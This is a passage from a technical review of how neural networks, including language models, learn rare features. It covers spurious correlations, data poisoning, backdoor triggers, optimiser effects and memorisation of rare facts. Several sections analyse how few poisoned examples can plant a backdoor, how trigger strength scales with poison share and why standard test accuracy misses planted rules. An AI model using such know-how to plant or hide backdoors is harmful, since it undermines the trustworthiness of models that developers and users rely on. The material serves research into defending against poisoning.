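An earlier paper, *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022), partly deals with this problem by comparing the letter with random patches of the same size. The letter often had a larger effect than the patches, but the result varied greatly with the random seed used in training. In one test, adding the letter to the MNIST picture with the lowest estimated influence on its own prediction raised that influence to slightly above the highest in the dataset.

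A network can learn from an easy, correctly labelled picture even though the picture's gradient should be close to zero, possibly because the learning happens early in training, when the network may still predict even easy examples badly. On the artificial data, Hartley and colleagues counted about 40% of networks as having memorised the feature after the first pass through the training set.

### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the rule

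Ordinary test accuracy barely changed in Yang and colleagues' main experiments, even with thousands of marked pictures. It stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% on MNIST, 85.9% and 90.3% on Fashion, and 87.6% and 89.3% on CIFAR-10. This is what we should expect from simple arithmetic:

change in overall accuracy = share of test pictures with the pattern × change in accuracy on those pictures

If the pattern appears in 0.005% of test pictures, and the learned rule cuts accuracy on those pictures from 90% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by 0.004 percentage points. Accuracy varied far more than this between the CIFAR-10 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A test set of 10,000 pictures would contain, on average, only 0.5 pictures with the pattern.

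A larger test set may not reveal the problem, because developers often create test sets by setting aside a random part of the data they have collected. If the pattern appears only on zeros in that data, it will appear only on zeros in the test set, where the rule gives the right answer. The rule could even raise measured accuracy slightly. It causes errors only when the pattern appears on something else, which may not happen until people are using the model.

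A tester who knows the pattern can add it to ordinary pictures and look for a change in the network's output. A tester who doesn't know it would have to search an enormous number of possible patterns.

### Weakening or removing the rule

Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of regularisation. Weight decay penalises large weights, which discourages reliance on features that help with only a few examples. Input noise adds random variation to the training pictures, so a fixed pattern stands out less. In the linear model, weight decay and input noise both lower R by adding to the variance in the pattern's direction. At suitable settings, each reduced the spurious score and improved accuracy on pictures with the pattern, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, did not help without reducing ordinary accuracy. None of the three removed the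 link completely.

Hartley and colleagues conclude that regularisation does not prevent memorisation of a unique feature. They report the highest M among ten training runs for each technique, which suggests that some regularised networks still learned the feature. But the highest value is weak evidence of a technique's average effect, so their results are compatible with the partial benefit that Yang and colleagues found.

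Removing the marked pictures after training did not help much either. Yang and colleagues deleted all of them and trained the network for another 70 passes through the remaining data, as many as in the original training. The spurious scores stayed about the same, even when the network had learned the link from only three pictures. A mathematical method that estimates what the network would have been like without the deleted pictures did no better. Continued training may have had little effect because the network already predicted the remaining pictures well, and none of them contradicted the link.

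### Evidence from language models

These image experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Newer studies of language models confirm that training on a narrow signal can have wide effects, but their signals are less rare.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one text per experiment. One text made the invented claim that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model also used "vermilion" when completing sentences about the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers measured this spread, which they call priming, as:

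priming score = average over related prompts of [P(keyword) after training ÷ P(keyword) before training]

Priming was strong when the model had given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in the original text, and weak when the probability was higher. This pattern held across the PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama model families. It was already visible after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart. A text about a colour had much less effect on prompts about countries or jobs than on prompts about colours.

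The text was presented only a few times, but it was not rare during that period. It made up about 0.6% of the training examples, because it appeared once every 20 batches and each batch held eight examples. That is more than 100 times the share of three pictures in MNIST. The score is also a ratio, so a word whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% scores 100 even though the model will still rarely use it.

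Sun and colleagues also found that a model can learn a text while applying it much less in other contexts. When they expanded texts to lead up to the surprising word more gradually, the median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in the other models. Discarding the largest 8% of parameter updates reduced the median score by 96% in PaLM-2, while the model still remembered the text. Learning an example and applying it elsewhere are therefore partly separate effects, though the researchers could not explain the mechanism.

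Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues come closer to the image experiments in *LoRA Users Beware* (2025). They fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters to classify text, after adding a single irrelevant token to training examples of one class. In one test, where every training example of that class contained the token, the fine-tuned model assigned 24,686 of 25,000 test texts containing the token to that class, compared with 14,003 for the base model. In a related test with the token in half the examples, accuracy on clean text stayed mostly flat. The lowest proportion they tried was 25%, so the study shows that one token can control a larger model's answers but doesn't show that a few examples are enough. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines how far planted rules spread beyond the exact trigger and how much this varies between training runs.

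### Accidental patterns and deliberate triggers

A backdoor trigger is also a pattern that a network has linked to an answer. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can distinguish triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack. They added realistic hats to some training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in pictures of other things. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ImageNet classifier trained on unaltered data answer "tennis ball".

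A feature's strength can be defined as how much the model's output on inputs with that feature changes when one more example of it is added to the training set. Adding one picture of a rare dog breed can greatly improve accuracy on that breed, while adding another picture with grass in it changes little. By this measure, an effective backdoor trigger is a strong feature.

A backdoor is a correlation that someone planted on purpose, and it is usually stronger than an accidental one because the attacker can choose a trigger pattern that stands out and add more copies of it. Many attackers also change the labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the shape of a marked zero already explained its label, which left little for the pattern to explain. But if an attacker labels a marked picture of a horse "dog", the horse is evidence against the label and only the trigger supports it, so training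 has to give the trigger much more weight to fit the example.

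## What gradient training does with a rare feature

An attacker needs either a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the training set, depending on how training on the rest of the data changes the trigger's parameters. In the simplest case, clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them leaves those parameters unchanged, and only the number of times the trigger has appeared matters.

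### A weight that only the trigger moves

Take a classifier with two labels that adds up contributions from the features of an input. The total is a score, z, and the probability of the attacker's label is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

One feature is the trigger, which is 1 in poisoned examples and 0 in clean ones. It contributes its value times a weight, w, to z, and w starts at zero. Suppose for now that the rest of a poisoned example favours neither label, so z = w and P starts at 50%.

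With the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for w on a poisoned example is:

gradient = −(1 − P) × trigger value

The factor 1 − P makes the update largest when the model assigns the attacker's label a low probability. In a clean example the trigger value is 0, so the gradient for w is exactly zero, however badly the model predicts that example, and w keeps the value it had after the last poisoned example.

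With a step size of 0.1, each exposure to the trigger adds 0.1 / (1 + exp(w)) to the weight. If we treat the steps as continuous and add them up from w = 0, the weight after k exposures satisfies, approximately:

w + exp(w) = 1 + 0.1k

| Exposures (k) | Weight (w) | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 50 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.18 | 90% |
| 250 | 3.13 | 96% |
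| 1,000 | 4.57 | 99% |

The equation does not include the amount of clean data, so 250 exposures give 96% whether the training set also holds ten thousand clean examples or ten billion. The counts do depend on the step size, and a step size of 0.01 would make every count in the table ten times larger. The illustration therefore shows how a count can be independent of the dataset's size, but not why the count should be 250.

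An attacker who also changes the labels needs more exposures. Suppose the other features of a poisoned example give the attacker's label a probability of 1%, and plentiful clean data keep those features' weights fixed. The trigger's weight then has to offset a score of −4.6. Reaching 50% takes about 56 exposures, and reaching 90% takes about 158, compared with 102 in the neutral case. The increase is moderate because the early updates are nearly full size.

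A stronger trigger needs far fewer exposures. If the trigger's value is 10 instead of 1, each exposure moves the weight ten times as far, and each unit of weight adds ten times as much to the score. One exposure therefore changes the score 100 times as much at first. This is one reason the strongest patterns in Yang and colleagues' image experiments needed only one to three examples.

### Weight decay and shared features

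With weight decay, the trigger's weight shrinks slightly at every training step, so it shrinks more between exposures when they are further apart. The next table shows the state after 250 exposures if each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000.

| Steps between exposures | Probability after 250 exposures |
|---|---|
| Any number, without weight decay | 96% |
| 100 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 84% |
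| 10,000 | 60% |

With more clean data between exposures, the same number of poisoned examples now has a weaker effect. In the last two rows, further exposures at the same spacing would barely strengthen the effect, because each gap removes about as much as each exposure adds.

Experiments on rare words show a similar pattern. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, at several levels of weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the average training loss only from 0.051 to 0.068. With every token type weighted equally, so that rare tokens counted as much as common ones, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163, but accuracy by token type fell only from 98.8% to 98.7%. Weight decay had made the models less confident about rare tokens without often changing their top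 answer, just as the attacker's label in the table is still the more likely one at 60%.

Clean examples that contain the feature have a more direct effect. Suppose k poisoned examples and c clean examples contain it, the clean ones have the other label, and nothing else separates the two groups. Each poisoned example pushes the weight up in proportion to 1 − P, and each clean one pushes it down in proportion to P. Training settles where these balance:

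P = k / (k + c)

If the feature occurs in one clean example per million, a dataset of 10 million has 10 clean examples with the feature, and 250 poisoned examples make P settle at 96%. A dataset of a billion has 1,000 such clean examples, and the same 250 poisoned ones make P settle at 20%. P depends on the poison's share of the examples containing the feature, so the attacker needs more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. If clean data never contain the feature, that share is 100% at any dataset size.

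Larger batches can also weaken an exposure. Training programs usually average the gradient over a batch, so doubling the batch size without changing the step size halves how far one poisoned example moves the weight. This calculation applies to plain gradient descent, which is rarely used to train large language models.

### How Adam treats rarely updated weights

The standard optimiser for language models is Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each parameter. It keeps a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second:

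update = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

Under Adam, a parameter with a steady gradient moves by about one learning rate per step, whatever the gradient's size. For a trigger's weight, the running averages of the gradient and its square both fade towards zero while the trigger is absent. When the trigger reappears after a long gap, the average of squares comes almost entirely from the new gradient. With common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, Adam's formula implies that this single appearance moves the weight by a total of about 32 learning rates over the next few dozen steps. If the trigger appears every 100 steps, each appearance moves the weight by only about 10 learning rates.

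Under Adam, each exposure therefore has a larger effect when exposures are widely spaced, though weight decay reduces that effect. Adam also cancels out the size of the gradient, so averaging over a larger batch shrinks the update much less than it otherwise would. These calculations are for one isolated weight, and a full network may respond less to spacing. Souly and colleagues found that the density of poison in batches had minimal impact on the attack's success.

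In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) compared gradient descent and Adam on rare words. They trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. The same thing happened with images when they added about 10,000 artificial classes to MNIST, with five examples each. The new classes made up half of the data, and gradient descent made almost no progress on that half.

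The most common classes limit how large the step size in gradient descent can be before training becomes unstable, so a larger step size would not fix the slow learning of rare classes. The model learns a class that is 1,000 times rarer about 1,000 times more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that the problem gets worse as the vocabulary grows if word frequencies follow Zipf's law, but not if they fall off much faster.

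Kunstner and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified problem where every class has its own input feature, the loss of a class under gradient descent falls as 1 / (frequency × training time). Frequency multiplied by time is the number of exposures, so this is the same law as in the illustration, where the loss after many exposures is roughly 1 / (0.1k). They then showed that under sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on frequency. The proof uses the gradient of the whole dataset at every step, so even the rarest class always contributes. With small batches, a feature that is missing from the batch contributes nothing, so the number of exposures still limits learning.

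Rare tokens in the output behave differently from rare features in the input. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at every step. Training lowers a rare token's probability slightly at nearly every step, because another token is correct, and raises it by much more on the few steps where the rare token is correct. Under plain gradient descent, these changes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency.

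With Adam they balance at a lower probability, according to Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. The average of squared gradients is largest just after the token has appeared, so Adam shrinks the upward push most. Later in the gap the average has faded, and Adam enlarges the downward pushes. For a simpler relative of Adam, and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derives:

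predicted probability / true frequency → κ / (2 × (exp(κ/2) − 1))

Here κ is the number of steps between appearances divided by the number of steps over which the average fades. The ratio is 0.77 when κ is 1, 0.22 when it is 5 and 0.03 when it is 10. Lowering the learning rate does not help, because it shrinks the pushes in both directions equally. In simulations with random appearances, the shortfall at high κ was even larger. With a fading time of 20 steps and batches of 4,096 tokens, κ exceeds 1 for any token rarer than about 12 in a million. By the same formula, batches of 4 million tokens would lower that threshold about a thousandfold, so the bias may affect only extremely rare tokens in the largest training runs.

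Kar's result is compatible with the earlier finding that Adam helps with rare words, because Kunstner and colleagues measured how fast the loss falls during training, while Kar calculates where the probabilities end up. For poisoning, the difference between rare inputs and rare outputs suggests that a rare trigger paired with ordinary output words is easier to keep in a model than a rare output word, although neither paper tested backdoors.

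The choice of optimiser could change how well a model learns rare material. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that models learn rare classes better when trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out its updates across the directions of a weight matrix, than with Adam. In a simplified one-layer model, training with Muon led to all classes being learned about equally well, while with Adam the errors could vary widely depending on how the model represented each class. An optimiser that helps a model learn rare facts might also help it learn rare poisoned examples, but the paper did not examine this.

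### Lazy training and feature learning

The single-weight illustration assumes that the network already has a separate feature for the trigger, but real networks build their features during training. In lazy training, the internal representation stays nearly fixed, and training in effect only fits weights on top of it. In feature learning, the representation adapts to the data, including any poisoned data.

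Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, compare the two in a model that they can solve exactly. Clean inputs form two overlapping clouds of points, one for each label. The attacker takes a share π of one cloud, shifts those points by a distance α in the trigger's direction, and gives them the other label. The classifier computes:

score = w·x + (β/2) × (u·x)² + c

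The first term is a weighted sum of the input's features. In the second, u·x measures how far the input lies in a direction u, and squaring it makes distant points stand out. Seddik and Seddik set β to zero for lazy training. For feature learning, they point u at the trigger, adjusting for the normal variation in the data, and β is learned in training. The fit minimises the average squared error, assuming unlimited data.

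When the poison share is zero, training sets β to zero, because the squared term doesn't help separate the clean clouds. Poisoned points lie much farther from the centre in the trigger's direction than clean points do, so the squared term can pick them out. At small poison shares, β grows in proportion to πα². On a triggered input, β multiplies a squared distance of about α², so the squared term shifts the score in proportion to πα⁴. The lazy model has only an ordinary weight on the trigger, which grows in proportion to πα and shifts the score in proportion to πα².

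To keep the same attack success rate as the poison becomes rarer, the attacker must keep these products constant:

- lazy training: α proportional to π^(−1/2)
- feature learning: α proportional to π^(−1/4)

The next table uses these laws to show the trigger strength needed for a 90% success rate when the best clean classifier is 93% accurate. Strength is measured in multiples of the spread (one standard deviation) of clean data in the trigger's direction.

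| Poison share | Lazy training | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

In both cases, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which is negligible for rare poison. Feature learning does not raise the highest success rate an attacker can reach as the poison share approaches zero, but it lets the attacker reach that rate with a much weaker trigger.

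Tests based on image data support the two exponents for poison shares from 1% to 36%. Seddik and Seddik used pairs of classes from three datasets: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured the averages and variation of each pair, then drew 10,000 artificial points with the same statistics. Models trained on these points followed slopes close to −1/4 and −1/2. The experiments did not test the much smaller shares that matter for language models.

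With 1% poison and a trigger strength of 1 on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 97% of inputs with feature learning and 15% without. Clean accuracy also differed (97% with feature learning, 85% without), although in theory it should be the same. The two models must have differed in something besides the trigger detector, so this comparison probably overstates the detector's effect. In a separate experiment with a neural network, the attack needed a weaker trigger under feature learning than under lazy training at every poison share.

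The analysis also assumes that u points at the trigger, but real training has to find that direction. Seddik and Seddik tested this by training all the parameters together with 10% poison. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum possible overlap with a weak trigger and 64% with a strong one, and the success rate was within 3 percentage points of the best achievable. Much less overlap may be enough, since they estimate that the −1/4 law takes over once the overlap exceeds about π^(1/4) of the maximum, which is 10% for a poison share π of 0.01%. They did not test whether training reaches even that overlap when poison is so rare.

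### Why the laws do not give a constant count

Under both laws, an attack with a fixed trigger strength still needs a fixed poison share. If the clean data grow 20-fold while the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the share falls by a factor of 20. The trigger must then be √20 ≈ 4.5 times as strong in lazy training, or 20^(1/4) ≈ 2.1 times as strong with feature learning.

Seddik and Seddik offer their result as a mechanism for the nearly constant poison counts that Souly and colleagues measured, but it can explain at most part of that finding, because feature learning makes dilution easier to overcome without eliminating it. Trigger strength also has no obvious counterpart in text, where a phrase is either present or absent. A larger model might represent the same phrase more distinctly, which would act like a stronger trigger, but this does not follow from the theory.

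The single-weight illustration gave a different answer because its clean data had no variation in the trigger's direction. In Seddik and Seddik's model, every direction contains some ordinary variation, so the clean points limit how much weight the trigger can get. At any poison share, the required strength is proportional to the size of that variation and shrinks towards zero with it. Whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters therefore depends heavily on how much the clean data vary in the trigger's direction.

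In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured general damage to language models, meaning how much worse they predicted clean text as the poison share increased. They did not test backdoors, and they used larger shares than backdoor studies do. The damage was roughly proportional to a power of the share. If the loss were smooth around its optimum, the exponent would be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

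Halder and colleagues trace such exponents to long-tailed data. In their linear model, limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out poison but also discards information from rare clean examples, so the best limit depends on the share of poisoned data. For one tail heaviness, when data are limited relative to the model's size, the damage grows as the poison share to the power 0.6, so cutting the share 100-fold would cut the damage only about 16-fold.

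### Unused directions and spare capacity

If clean data leave a direction unused, a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models. The trained classifier splits into two parts at right angles, one fitted to the clean data and one fitted to the poison. The poisoned part has no effect on clean inputs, so the poisoned and clean models give identical answers to them. In experiments on real datasets with an added unused dimension, the two models made the same predictions on 100 clean test inputs.

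When the direction overlaps with clean data, their guarantee for linear classifiers requires a poisoned example with a strength of roughly:

n × τ × R

Here n is the number of clean examples, R is the length of the longest one as a vector, and τ is the largest overlap between the poisoned example and any clean one (0 for none, 1 for the same direction). The formula allows for the worst case, in which every clean example counteracts the poison as much as possible. One poisoned example is then still enough, but its strength must grow with n. If the overlap is zero, the required strength depends only on the regularisation, not on n.

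In practice, the attack worked with much weaker examples than the formula calls for. For Spambase, a spam dataset with about 2,000 training examples and 57 attributes, the formula gives a strength of about 1,000 times R, but the experiments succeeded with a poisoned example no longer than R. Across seven datasets with at most about 50,000 training examples, one poisoned example produced the attacker's answer on every triggered test input.

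These results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker must know the size of the training set, the range of the data and the training method, and must later be able to add a strong enough pattern to inputs. On CIFAR-10, the pattern added at test time was, as a vector, about four times as long as the longest clean picture. The proof for neural networks also requires very wide layers whose weights stay close to their starting values, so it is most relevant to lazy training. The proof does not cover language models, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a defender could spot such an extreme example.

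Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a more general condition. They define memorisation capacity as the number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs, which clean data essentially never contain, that a type of model could label in any way at all while still getting every clean input right. If the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, a backdoor of the kind they define is impossible. If it is at least one, an attacker can succeed with a number of poisoned examples on the order of:

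(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε

The VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, is the largest number of points that this type of model can label in every possible way. The attack fails on at most a share ε of triggered inputs, and δ is the chance that this guarantee does not hold. The guarantee does not depend on the number of clean examples, so the poisoned share of the training data can be arbitrarily small.

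For a linear classifier, memorisation capacity comes from directions in which clean data do not vary. If the inputs have 100 dimensions but clean data vary in only 60 of them, the capacity is at least 40. The capacity is zero if clean data fill a solid region in every direction and the classifier's boundary passes through the region's centre. More flexible models can have spare capacity even when clean data cover every possible input. Manoj and Blum give the example of a classifier on the line from 0 to 1 that can switch labels more often than the task requires. The extra switches let it give a different label to a short stretch of the line, which must be small enough to contain practically no clean data.

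The theorem covers two-label problems in which the learner finds a model that fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. It does not cover gradient descent that stops early, or weight decay that prevents a perfect fit. It gives a number of poisoned examples that is enough for an attack, not the minimum needed, and that number can be very large. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers, a 10% failure rate gives about 31,000 poisoned examples before any constant factor. The VC dimension generally rises with network size, so the formula allows for larger models needing more poison, but the counts that Souly and colleagues measured hardly changed with model size. Spare capacity can explain why adding clean data doesn't necessarily stop an attack, but not why a few hundred documents are enough.

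## How often a language model must see something to learn it

Repeating a passage, recalling a fact and acting on that fact can take a language model very different numbers of exposures, where an exposure is one appearance of the item in training. Suppose a local newspaper reports once that the old bridge in a small town is closed to lorries. After training on the report, a model might be able to continue its first sentence word for word. It might answer "Which bridge in the town can't lorries use?", a question that appeared nowhere in its training data. Or it might plan a lorry's route to avoid the bridge, even if the request doesn't mention the closure.

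### Facts and the number of documents

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compares how often models answer trivia questions correctly with how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of questions right when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

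People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare subjects are not simply harder. However, the people had the relevant text in front of them. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on questions with few, which the first model could seldom answer anyway.

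The document counts overstate how often a model saw each fact. When the researchers read 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, so ten documents may include about three statements of the fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that this is one reason learning looks slower in natural text than in controlled experiments. In its own tests, which used invented facts and models with 360 million parameters, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 exposures to 100 helped about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted only documents in which a language model had confirmed the answer, and accuracy was still more than twice as high for questions with over 50 documents as for those with one to five.

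Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, controlled the number of exposures directly by mixing biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. They trained small models of about 42 million parameters on the resulting billion-token corpus. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall climbed from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 exposures. The test prompts were training sentences cut off just before the answer, so recalling a fact in response to a new question would probably have taken more exposures.

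Average loss is a poor measure of how well a model has learned such facts. When Lu and Zhang trained the same models with less precise, 4-bit arithmetic, the loss on ordinary web text rose by only about 2%, but the models needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall.

### Learning and forgetting between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) followed the process step by step. They continued training partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, with 120 passages about fictional subjects mixed in. Of these, 40 appeared once, 40 appeared ten times in identical words, and 40 appeared ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances.

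Each exposure quickly raised the log probability of the right answers, but the gain then began to fade. The gains were larger in the model with 7 billion parameters than in the one with 1 billion. They were no larger in models trained on 1.5 trillion tokens than in those trained on 170 billion, so training on more text does not by itself make a model better at learning new facts.

The forgetting followed a simple curve:

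share of the gain retained ≈ 1 − a × log₁₀(steps since the last exposure)

For the larger model, every tenfold increase in the number of training steps removed another 14% to 26% of the original gain. If this trend continues, the gain reaches zero after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the test. Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between a fact's appearances at which a model can still accumulate it. If the gap is longer, each gain disappears before the next one arrives, and the model never learns the fact however long training lasts.

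They measured forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, while the curve reaches zero after roughly 20,000 or more. The threshold is therefore extrapolated far beyond the measurements, and they caution that the real one may differ.

### A fact seen 50 times in small and large corpora

Take a fact that appears 50 times at regular intervals, in training that processes 4 million tokens per step. Suppose that each exposure doubles the probability of the right answer, and that each of these gains then fades separately:

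share retained = 1 − 0.23 × log₁₀(steps since the exposure)

The slope of 0.23 comes from one of Chang and colleagues' tests, in which the model saw each passage in varied wordings and then had to complete new paraphrases of sentences from the passage. With this slope, a gain disappears after about 22,000 steps, or 89 billion tokens. The table shows the total that remains of all 50 gains when training ends, one full interval after the last exposure.

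| Size of corpus | Steps between exposures | Gains remaining | Probability of the answer, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | 500 | 4.2 | 18% |
| 500 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.7 | 1.6% |
| 5 trillion tokens | 25,000 | 0 | 1% |

At the end of training, 44 of the 50 exposures in the smallest corpus still contribute something. In the largest corpus, none do, and another 500 exposures at the same spacing would not help.

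This depends on the curve falling all the way to zero. If 5% of each gain never faded, 50 exposures would leave the equivalent of at least 2.5 full gains in a corpus of any size, and the probability would end near 6% even in the largest corpus. The number of exposures would then matter however far apart they were.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report a longer test in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the final 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a later model in the same series, after replacing 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. They chose these documents by coin flip, one from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They then compared the resulting model with the official one, which was trained on the same data apart from the replacements.

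Documents from the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps kept at most 21% of their measured peak effect by the end. That is more than the curve in the example would predict. But the learning rate fell to zero during this stage, which slows forgetting, so we can't tell how much of the effect would remain after trillions more tokens at a high learning rate.

A single exposure raised a document's log probability by an average of 0.022 per token, making each token about 2% more likely. This was too small to identify individual documents reliably. Comparing the two models' probabilities caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the same test began to catch most papers at between four and eight copies. After the full official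 post-training, 89% of the effect of a single exposure remained.

A steady rise in log probability can produce a sudden change in answers. If the correct answer starts with a probability of one in a million and each exposure doubles it, the probability is still below 0.1% after nine exposures but above 50% after 19. This may be why recall in Lu and Zhang's experiment stayed low for the first eight exposures and then rose steeply.

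### How current models compare

Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions with little support in the training data. Newer results make this estimate look too pessimistic, at least for storing facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, though those were probably not the rarest facts.

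Even strong models have trouble producing facts that are rare in their training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. As coverage of an event increased, the models became able to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. For lottery numbers, the least covered of the three, the models did not fully reach the stage of producing the answer for any year.

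Larger models can also recall one answer to an obscure question without recalling all of them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on rare facts for which sources document several answers. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions for which the model gave no verified answer fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion. The share for which it gave every documented answer rose from 1.7% to only 32%.

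*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes the recall of scholarly references as an S-shaped curve. Recall was close to zero for small models and rare topics, rose steadily with the logarithm of model size and topic frequency, then levelled off. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models.

Developers sometimes plan to leave rare facts to a search tool instead of storing them in the model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on the language model of that name, describes such a plan, in which the model itself learns broad knowledge. In the report's tests on short factual questions, a smaller model with search did substantially better than a larger one without it.

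### Repeating text word for word

Researchers usually test verbatim memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that the share of passages a model could reproduce grew steadily with the logarithm of the model's size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the beginning it was given. The effect of model size replicated well in other model families, but the effect of repetition was less regular.

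In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a book passage to reproduce a substantial part of it. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters needed fewer.

### The Hubble experiments

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the corpus grows but the number of copies stays the same, which neither of the results above shows. Its eight core models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of sizes, one model trained on ordinary text and another on text with inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions.

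Each item was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, after existing matches were removed so that the counts would be accurate. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus (about 17 inserted items per batch) and 0.016% of the larger one (3.4 per batch).

With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on the larger corpus, for nearly every kind of text and test. This may be because the copies are further apart in the larger corpus, which leaves more time for forgetting. The first two rows of the worked example above show the gaps for the same two corpus sizes.

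Larger models needed fewer copies of a passage to learn it. The table shows how often the models trained on 500 billion tokens had a lower loss on an inserted passage from a little-read book than on a similar passage that was never inserted (chance is 50%).

| Copies in training | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 54% |
| 4 | 50% | 56% |
| 16 | 55% | 73% |
| 64 | 73% | 99.6% |
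| 256 | 99.9% | 100% |

By this measure, 16 copies affected the larger model about as much as 64 copies affected the smaller one. Loss is a more sensitive test than exact reproduction. When the larger model was trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss, but a difference in exact reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent an item is relative to the size of the corpus. Their results show clearly that the number of copies alone does not predict memorisation, whereas in Souly and colleagues' experiments the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant. The evidence that relative frequency determines memorisation is weaker. If it did, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 80 copies in 500 billion, but the experiments did not include such a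 pair.

Timing made a large difference too. In another six models, Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies during one half or one quarter of training. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorised them, even though earlier versions of it had. When they came only in the last quarter, the final model memorised more than if the copies had been spread throughout training. To reduce memorisation of sensitive text, the researchers recommend using a larger corpus and putting the sensitive text early in training.

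### Why repeating a text is not the same as using it

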